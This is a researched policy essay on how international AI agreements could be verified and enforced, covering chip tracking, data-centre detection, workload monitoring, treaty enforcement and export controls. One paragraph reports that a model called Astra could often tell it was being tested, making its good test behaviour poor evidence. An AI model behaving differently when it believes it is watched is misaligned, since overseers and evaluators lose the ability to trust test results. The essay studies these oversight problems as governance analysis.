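How fast inspectors must work depends on what a government could gain by cheating before it is caught. In the example of a pause between two governments, each gained 2 points while both complied, and one that secretly cheated gained 6 until the other noticed. If these are yearly gains and a cheat gains nothing once caught, complying for ten years brings 20 points, so a government gains more by cheating only if it goes unnoticed for more than three years and four months, which would give inspectors plenty of time. They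 would have much less time if a finished model gave its owner a lead that nobody could reverse. A large training run can take about a hundred days, and inspectors would have to find it before it ended.

### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, divides the work of checking a limit on training into separate jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared training runs happened as described, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has a large group of undeclared chips. The last job is the hardest, because a government can't prove that no other runs took place by showing inspectors the ones that did.

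To check compliance with a testing rule, inspectors need to know that the testers did their work properly and that the model they tested is the one the company uses. A cryptographic commitment can help with the second. This is a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights, and changing the weights would change the string. The company hands over the string during the test, and inspectors can later compare it with one calculated from the model in use.

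A complete shutdown is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors only have to find the chips and confirm that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this reliable even where other monitoring leaves doubts. A pause that stopped training but let companies keep serving their customers would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to tell the two kinds of work apart. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is no expert, surveys the tools for this and concludes that they aren't ready. A pause today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, and better tools would allow governments to turn them back on. Few governments would reassure a rival by switching off the AI that their banks and hospitals use, so whether a pause is politically possible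 could depend on those tools.

### Finding the chips

Suppose treaty members want to be sure that nobody carries out a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity, completes about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. The run therefore takes about 14.5 million chip-days, or roughly 145,000 chips running for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips draw about 200 megawatts.

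The manufacturers' sales records are the obvious place to look for 145,000 chips. This is practical because the supply chain is narrow: only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the special memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it couldn't identify.

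Sales records show who bought a chip, but the chip may have moved since. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. That is three times as many as the run in the example would need.

Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This might show that a chip sold to a company in Texas is still in North America, but not which building it is in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes such measurements as typically very imprecise, although they can be much more precise if the trusted computer is nearby. *International Security Applications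 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds random visits, in which inspectors check that the registered owner still has the chip.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, so a 200-megawatt site should be easy to find. Epoch AI has located data centres housing only 15 per cent of frontier chips, but it looked for large sites and used public sources. Intelligence agencies could presumably find many more.

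### How long counting chips works

These methods get weaker as developers learn to produce the same ability with less computation. The table shows how the example changes if the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year and the chips stay the same.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 48,000 | 68 MW |
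| 2 | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |

After about two years and nine months, the run needs less than 10 megawatts, and satellites can no longer find it reliably. Reaching that point would take about five years at the slow end of Ho and colleagues' estimated range for algorithmic progress, and less than two at the fast end.

Inspectors could enforce a fixed limit of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for much longer, because a run of that size would still need 145,000 of these chips. But to keep out equally capable models, the members would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and each cut would add smaller data centres to the inspectors' list. MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would have to cover small data centres from the start. About 290 of these chips could reach that limit in 100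 days while drawing only 0.4 megawatts, so the treaty would have to rely on chip records and inspectors.

A register of chips should remain useful for longer than satellite images because it tracks each chip from the factory, however many chips a dangerous run needs. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could keep tracking new chips even as the threshold falls, but would have more trouble finding the chips that companies sold before the treaty. If a register covered 99.3 per cent of today's 20.2 million frontier chips, the missing ones would be just enough for the run in the example. Three years later, it would have to cover 99.97 per cent to give the same assurance. Governments therefore have good reason to start the register long before anyone agrees on a limit, and each can require its own companies to report their chips without waiting for a treaty.

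*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, compares AI verification with the checking that supports climate agreements. The comparison gets weaker over time, because a tonne of coal will release about as much carbon dioxide in ten years as it does now, but in the example the amount one chip can achieve in a day triples each year. Climate agreements can also tolerate larger errors, because the other 99 per cent of a country's emissions still count if it hides 1 per cent, whereas a register that misses 1 per cent of the world's AI chips could miss enough for a forbidden run.

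### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit them, which requires no new technology. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which nuclear inspection methods could carry over to AI. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and confirm that a machine is off, but they can't tell by looking at a running chip whether it is training a model or answering a customer.

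Electricity use gives some indication of compliance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods by how close they are to working, and classes rough power monitoring as ready to use. But power use alone isn't enough to tell AI training from, for example, a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. The billing records that cloud companies already keep are also ready to use. They show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but don't cover companies that own their chips.

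Software that combines power use with data on networks and chip activity does better. In one set of tests it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the computers' operators were cooperating. Even a small error rate would create a lot of work. If a data centre runs 1,000 permitted jobs a month and the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, inspectors have 50 false alarms to investigate.

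Research on these methods was mostly at an early stage in 2026. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), from October, used simulated data because real measurements were lacking. A month later, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cited recordings of the current that Nvidia's H200 chips draw during training and other work, as well as a new test facility with measuring instruments attached to its chips. Measurements from real chips are a clear improvement, but conditions in a test facility are much more favourable than in a rival's data centre.

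#### Sampled training records

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check a developer's declarations without watching every computation. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would later retrieve some snapshots and ask the developer to show which declared run had produced them. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a violation. Governments would also monitor chip sales so that nobody could stockpile large numbers of chips outside the system.

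Sampling works well for large runs. If a forbidden run occupied a tenth of a data centre's chips, inspectors who retrieved snapshots from 30 chips at random would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one chip from the run. If the run occupied only a hundredth, the chance would be 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to raise it to 95 per cent. Inspectors therefore have to sample more chips to detect smaller runs, but their workload remains manageable.

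Proving that the records are genuine is harder, and Shavit left this as a technical problem for others to solve. Ansari still places mathematical proofs of training among the least mature methods. Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared run to see whether they get the same result, and check whether all the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done in that time. Baker and colleagues consider this promising but expect it to need separate computers that both sides trust.

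#### Security features in chips

Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets the owner prove to an outsider which program ran on secret data without revealing the data. Engineers have also proposed new features, such as a counter that records every operation or a circuit that stops the chip when it has used up an allowance. One such design would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100. Nobody has built a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

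China and the United States would also have to trust security features in each other's chips. That would be hard because, as Harack and colleagues point out, nobody can examine the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They see more promise in separate devices that monitor the cables between chips. These devices can be much simpler than the chips, so both governments could inspect them or build them together, perhaps after only several months of concentrated work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a device, which would record a computing cluster's network traffic in a way that both sides could trust, but so far it is only an outline design.

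#### Whistleblowers

People may notice violations that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, and also suggest interviewing staff. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

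A whistleblower programme is probably the cheapest check available, but it would work better in some countries than in others. An engineer in California can go to a journalist and later find another job, while one in a Chinese military laboratory might go to prison for doing the same. Fewer people could also know about a run as AI systems do more of the research. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer to use staff as extra evidence rather than make an agreement depend on them.

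### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues judged which kinds of agreement governments could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They assumed difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and secret military uses of AI.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
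| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

This is encouraging for limits on training and for testing rules, which mostly concern data centres. But the five years start only when governments make the effort, and the problem gets harder while they wait. If the threefold decline continued, the run in the example would need only about 600 chips after five years. Such a long extrapolation may well be wrong, but governments could easily be too late if they don't pay for the tools until they want a treaty.

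*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, is more cautious. It divides the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, with help from public authorities and companies. Pilot projects would help show how close the tools are to being usable. For example, an American and a Chinese company could each let outside engineers attach measuring devices to a few hundred chips doing unimportant work. This would show whether the devices worked while revealing few secrets.

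### Military and commercial secrets

The same data centre may train commercial models and analyse satellite images for an army. War on the Rocks lists what an inspector checking a training limit there could learn, including how quickly the country could assemble computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Even brief summaries, if a rival collected enough of them, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Better AI makes this worse, because analysis that helps inspectors find violations also helps them work out secrets from harmless data.

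Compliance with the ban on biological weapons is hard to check because a fermenter that can produce a weapon can also produce beer or vaccines. The treaty still has no permanent inspection system, partly because companies and governments wanted to protect their secrets. An AI data centre is much easier to find than a fermenter, but its purpose is just as hard to tell from the outside.

Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard together. The governments would have to agree on where to put it. A developer would send its model and training records there in encrypted form, computers would run the agreed checks, and only the results would come out. If this worked, inspectors could confirm that a Chinese model had passed a test without learning anything else about it. According to War on the Rocks, it is conjecture that any monitoring could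 separate evidence from secrets this cleanly against a determined government.

### Models that companies use themselves

Many rules apply only when a company offers a model to customers, but a company can use a powerful model in its own research long before selling it. China's binding rules apply to companies that provide a public service, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Regulators there can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role while a model is in development. Amodei's plan for evaluators inside each laboratory would fill this gap, though China and the Pentagon might not want foreigners in that role.

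Governments have little practice in checking even their own companies' claims. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers to report how much computation they used, without an independent technical way to confirm the figures. California is trying to go further with Senate Bill 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how the law leaves companies to design and disclose their own safety practices but gives public bodies the power to verify what they claim. A state that learned to verify these claims well would have useful experience to offer an international inspectorate.

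### What a safe model would look like

Burnham's principles for a G20 agreement include independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On the day he set them out, he cited a letter in which AISI wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". That makes it unclear what inspectors should verify. If a treaty required developers to use those techniques, inspectors could confirm that a company had used them all and still not know whether its model was safe.

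Tests have a similar weakness. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. If a model can tell it is being tested, its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. She also says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. An inspector checking only that the tests had taken place would have found nothing wrong.

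This is partly why so many proposals limit computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments might ideally approve each dangerous project based on a detailed argument that it is safe, but it uses limits on training as a substitute because AI safety is still poorly understood. Inspectors can at least count operations. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule can be perfectly verifiable and still fail to achieve its purpose, as a limit on operations might.

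Governments could still verify some useful things now, such as whether a company gave testers the right model and reported what the testers found. They could also begin a pause in training without an agreed measure of safety, since inspectors would only need to know that training had stopped. But governments would need such a measure to decide when to end the pause. Without one, the government most eager to resume could claim that its models were already safe enough.

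## Whether countries can be made to comply

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can report it but can't stop it. In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked what governments would do after they detected a breach of an arms treaty, and AI negotiators will need an answer too. If the other members only complain, a government that expects to gain a lot from cheating may not mind being caught.

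### Which treaties have worked

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties for *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* and ran a statistical analysis on the 82 better ones. According to Democracy Without Borders, they searched 24,096 records to find the studies, so good evaluations are rare. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security mostly did not.

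*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This suggests that inspections alone may not make countries comply with an AI treaty, although governments still need inspectors to know when to impose a penalty. Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to have weaker effects.

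*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade rules are easier to enforce because governments exchange concessions and can take them back. If India puts an illegal tariff on Brazilian sugar, Brazil can tax Indian medicines. But a government can't usefully respond to torture in another country by torturing its own citizens. A pause in AI training is closer to trade because countries can punish a violation by resuming training, although a country that did so would also endanger itself.

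Hoffman and colleagues studied only treaties among more than two countries, so they had no evidence on a deal between the United States and China alone. Penalties may also look more effective than they are if governments accept them mainly when they already intend to comply. But Bernauer and colleagues found that enforcement clauses did not significantly deter countries from ratifying environmental treaties, so negotiators who include such clauses may lose fewer members than they fear.

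### Punishment or help

Some scholars think compliance depends little on punishment. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often, breaches happen because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to carry it out, or the required changes take time. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, so governments rarely use them. Political scientists call this view the managerial school, because its members treat a breach as a problem to manage through clearer rules, technical help and talks.

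Chayes and Chayes also thought that signing a treaty changes the consequences of a violation. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system without a treaty against it, the United States would have built its own or made some other military move. Once the two countries had agreed in 1972 to limit such systems, the same act would have damaged every other area of their relations.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that countries comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses much less but still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier pieces. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979, for instance, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

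One model has two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. As the agreed tariff cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. Two rounds of retaliation are enough for a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanently ending cooperation after a single violation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model, but they suggest that two rivals might manage to slow AI development and still be unable to sustain a full pause.

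Oil tankers are a good test because the rules changed while the industry stayed much the same. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged at least three times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which made the discharges unnecessary. An inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain one that didn't, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Both the clearer rule and the detentions were probably necessary, though the managerial school credits the rule and Downs and colleagues credit the detentions.

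Arms control is better evidence for the managerial school. The treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s required deep cuts in American and Soviet missiles but had no provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues admit this but suspect that the collapse of Soviet power explains much of the cooperation. One of those treaties, on intermediate-range missiles, ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

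For AI, the better theory depends on the rule. A country that misses a deadline for reporting incidents may have no agency to investigate them, and training its officials would help more than a fine. A government that secretly continues a forbidden training run will probably stop only if it would lose more than it gained by continuing. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI probably requires little that either country would not do anyway. If both keep it, that will be good news but weak evidence that they would keep a pause.

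### What governments could use

Governments have several ways to make a violation costly or compliance worthwhile.

| Lever | Who holds it | Whom it can reach | How it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips | The United States, with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Countries that can't make advanced chips | Smuggling, rented chips and new factories in the target country |
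| Closing a market | The United States, the EU and China | Companies that want customers there | Customers come to depend on the product, or the company finds others |
| Tariffs | Countries that import a lot | Countries that export a lot to them | Exporters find other buyers or their governments retaliate |
| Fines | Governments with power over a company's property or sales | Companies, but not armies | Companies treat fines as a cost or leave |
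| Shared benefits | Members with the best models and chips | Countries that lack them | Open-weight models become good enough to replace them |
| Conditions for entry into force | The treaty's drafters | Countries afraid of being bound alone | They stop working once the treaty takes effect |

In Nordhaus's simulation of climate agreements, tariffs on countries that stayed out persuaded them to join mainly when the rule cost little to follow. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the ozone-depleting chemicals themselves. The closest equivalent for AI is to withhold chips from countries that don't join.

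### Withholding chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace the previous administration's licensing rule, but did not do so until 16 November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

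The new rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give a company based in China, or in any of about twenty other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. Sites that share work count as one data centre. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion, also need a licence.

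The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip could perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of capacity, together they would complete about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days. That is about a fortieth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so the rule would catch any Chinese company that rented enough chips abroad to train one, provided the data centre told the truth about its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre refuses to give its supplier this information, the rule presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

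The rule shows how far one country can reach without a treaty, and how its politics can interfere. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Governments may put off enforcement for a long time if they wait for a good moment to punish a trading partner.

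China's response to the H200 complicates the case for chip denial. The H200 isn't Nvidia's best chip, but Chinese companies have nothing as good. Trump let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China wanted to build its own chips but was probably many years behind.

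Chinese companies want Nvidia's H200 chips. About 600,000 are stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By the end of October, sellers on China's unofficial market were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent received some in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies have also ordered about 6 million units, for about $70 billion, of a weaker Nvidia chip that the United States lets them buy, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*.

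The high prices suggest that American restrictions hurt Chinese companies. The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that the Chinese government will accept some of that harm to make China less dependent on American chips. If so, denying China chips may work for several years and then lose most of its effect, and doing it more aggressively now would give China more reason to reduce that dependence faster.

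More fundamentally, the United States can't threaten to cut off its best chips if China breaks a treaty, because it already withholds them. A cutoff also wouldn't affect chips already in Chinese data centres, so a government that broke a pause could finish a hundred-day training run before the lack of new chips held it back. To use chips to encourage compliance, the United States would have to supply them while China complied and stop if it cheated. Renting them out would work better than selling them, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer the same day. American officials will judge licences under the new rule case by case, so they could in principle allow such a deal.

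### Fining companies

Companies are easier to punish than countries. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules on such models, withholding documents or refusing to let officials evaluate a model. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market.

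A company with 40 billion euros in revenue could face a fine of up to 1.2 billion. Suppose it would gain 500 million by skipping a safety evaluation. With a one-in-two chance of being caught, the expected fine would be 600 million, so skipping would be unprofitable. With a one-in-four chance, the expected fine would fall to 300 million, and skipping would be profitable. The maximum fine can therefore be large enough to deter a company from breaking a testing rule but far too small to make it comply with a pause, under which it might lose most of its business.

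The European Commission can collect a fine from a foreign company because the company has offices, bank accounts and customers in Europe. The company can appeal to a court, but its government can impose tariffs or send an army. When the Commission fined Google 2.95 billion euros in September 2025 over its advertising business, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. A small country that fined an American or Chinese AI company would be even more exposed to such threats.

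Fines would work best if each member of a treaty punished its own companies. A forbidden training run in California would then be a crime under American law, and China would need to respond only if the American government ignored it. This approach requires courts and officials who are willing to act against a national champion, and it can't help when the government itself ordered the run.

Governments are sometimes made to pay fines. In 2021 the EU's highest court ordered Poland to pay one million euros a day for ignoring a ruling about its judges. When Poland refused, the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. It could do this because Poland received large payments from the EU every year.

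An AI agreement could create the same kind of dependence by giving members continuing benefits, such as computing time or early warnings about attacks. This would appeal most to countries with no frontier developer. The United States and China would have less to lose from being cut off, because they would supply most of the benefits. Once a country has copied a benefit, threatening to withdraw it no longer puts pressure on that country, which is a reason to offer access to a model rather than its weights.

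### Waiting for the important countries

A treaty can reassure hesitant governments by taking effect only after certain countries join, but the drafters have to choose those countries carefully.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time. Nearly 180 countries have ratified it, but it is still not in force because nine of the 44 are not among them, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. By contrast, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons needed ratification by only the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries. It took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature, though France and China did not join until 1992.

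An AI pause treaty should probably require ratification by the United States, China and very few others before it takes effect. If it also required ratification by every country that makes equipment for chip factories, any of them could delay it to get an unrelated favour. Delay would be worse for AI than it was for nuclear tests, because a limit on training could be out of date before the last country ratified it.

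### The nuclear comparison

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into five countries that already had nuclear weapons and all the others, which promise never to get them. In return, the five promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the others to check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

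In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of this, since American protection gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped stop South Korea and Taiwan. But the treaty's inspections let countries show their neighbours that they were not building one. South Africa dismantled its six weapons and joined the treaty in 1991, and the IAEA then checked its records and facilities.

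Inspectors also missed a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which they discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Part of it was at sites close to those they had been visiting. Governments responded by giving the IAEA wider powers, though each country has to accept them separately. AI inspectors who visited only declared data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

North Korea is the best example of a country whose violations were detected but not stopped. It joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in in 1992. Their samples showed that it had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 the United States promised it fuel oil and help with two reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. That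 deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, claiming that only one day of its original notice remained, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006, and they have made the country poorer without making it give up its weapons. In 2024 Russia, which had been buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. Other countries may still have learned from North Korea's poverty that leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would make them poorer, but a government that values a weapon enough will accept that.

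Sanctions are even less likely to work on great powers. The five nuclear states choose which of their own sites the IAEA may inspect. They are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto any Council penalty against itself or an ally. The treaty against chemical weapons has the same flaw, because its members can refer serious cases to the Council but can't force it to act. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* points out that nobody who watched Syria's gas attacks would consider referral a potent threat.

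Great powers can also disable an institution that rules against them. The World Trade Organization, created in 1995, has unusually strong enforcement, because it authorises retaliation unless every member objects, including the country that won the case. But the United States has blocked new appointments to its appeals court, which has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019. A country that loses a case can therefore avoid a final ruling by appealing.

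The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that made a similar exception for the United States and China would leave out the countries it most needs to restrain. If both accepted limits, they could enforce them on everyone else, much as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. It would be harder for them to enforce the limits on each other.

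### What the United States and China could enforce

Neither the United States nor China can force the other to comply without hurting its own companies. The United States can withhold chips and access to its market, and China can withhold rare earths. An enforceable commitment between them therefore has to rely on responses that each government can make quickly and alone, with losses it would be willing to accept.

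The agreement would first need a precise limit, such as no training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations without an agreed test, so that both sides could recognise a breach. Accidents or unclear wording would still cause some disputes. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission to discuss complaints about their arms treaties in private, and an AI agreement could do the same. If a company broke the limit, its government might have thirty days to shut the run down and punish the company before the other side treated the violation as a breach by the state.

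The two governments would also have to agree in advance on how to respond to a real breach. If the only response is to abandon the whole agreement, the injured side may do nothing about a small violation. It would be better to suspend benefits first and let the injured side resume training only if the violation continued. Benefits should therefore come in instalments, so that they can be suspended. If China received rented computing worth $1 billion a month and could gain $20 billion from a forbidden training run, the United States would have to withhold the computing for at least 20 months to make cheating unprofitable. China would need something similar to withhold, perhaps regular shipments of rare earths.

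The withdrawal clause should guard against a repeat of what North Korea did. A country could leave after six months' notice, but its largest data centres would have to stay off and inspectors would have to remain until the notice ended. If it expelled them, the other side could resume training at once. Neither government should keep large stocks of idle chips that would let it restart quickly. The agreement would also have to survive an American election, because China would have little reason to rely on a promise that the next president could cancel with a signature.

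These terms could support a testing rule or a short pause, where the gains from cheating are limited. They would not be enough if either government believed that a few months of secret training could give it permanent military superiority. It would value that superiority more than any supply of rented chips or rare earths, and its rival might be unable to retaliate. To stop such a government, inspectors would have to find the training run before it finished, or its leaders would have to fear the resulting AI more than they wanted it.

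## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Since 2023 governments have mostly signed voluntary declarations about AI, and a different set of countries has signed each one. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let foreign inspectors check its training runs.

| Date | Agreement | Parties | Main duties | Legal force | Did the US and China join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Recognise the risks of frontier AI and work on them together | Voluntary | Both |
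| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Propose thresholds for severe risks | Voluntary | US only |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Voluntary | Companies from both |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on its parties once it takes effect | US signed but has not ratified; China has done neither |
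| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | 58 countries | Keep AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe | Voluntary | China only |
| August 2025 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Meet each year to discuss AI | No duty to regulate | Open to both |
| February 2026 | A Coruña principles on military AI | 35 countries | Keep humans accountable for AI weapons | Voluntary | Neither |
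| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations | Cooperate on access to AI and its safe use | Voluntary | Both |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries | Set up an AI body in Shanghai | Binding | China only |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Coordinate standards and explore a new institution | Voluntary | Neither |
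| September 2026 | Incident channel | US and China | Tell each other about serious AI incidents | Announced, but no treaty | Both |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | Nine states and nine companies | Share test results and incident reports; build ways to shut models down | Voluntary | Neither, though American companies signed |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Ten countries | Protect AI technology and supply chains | Political declaration | US only |

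### The first four summits

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Participating countries signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, Computer Weekly reported, but it set no limits on what anyone could build. A day later, ten of the countries and the EU made a more practical arrangement with nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Government agencies would test the companies' new models before and after release, according to Out-Law News. China signed the declaration but did not join the testing arrangement.

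At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments promised to define the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. For example, they might decide that a model is too dangerous to release if it lets an untrained person make a nerve agent. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* noted that the governments' statement gave few specifics. The statement suggested that testers consider a model's capabilities, safeguards and reach, but left the thresholds for the next summit. China attended but did not sign the statement.

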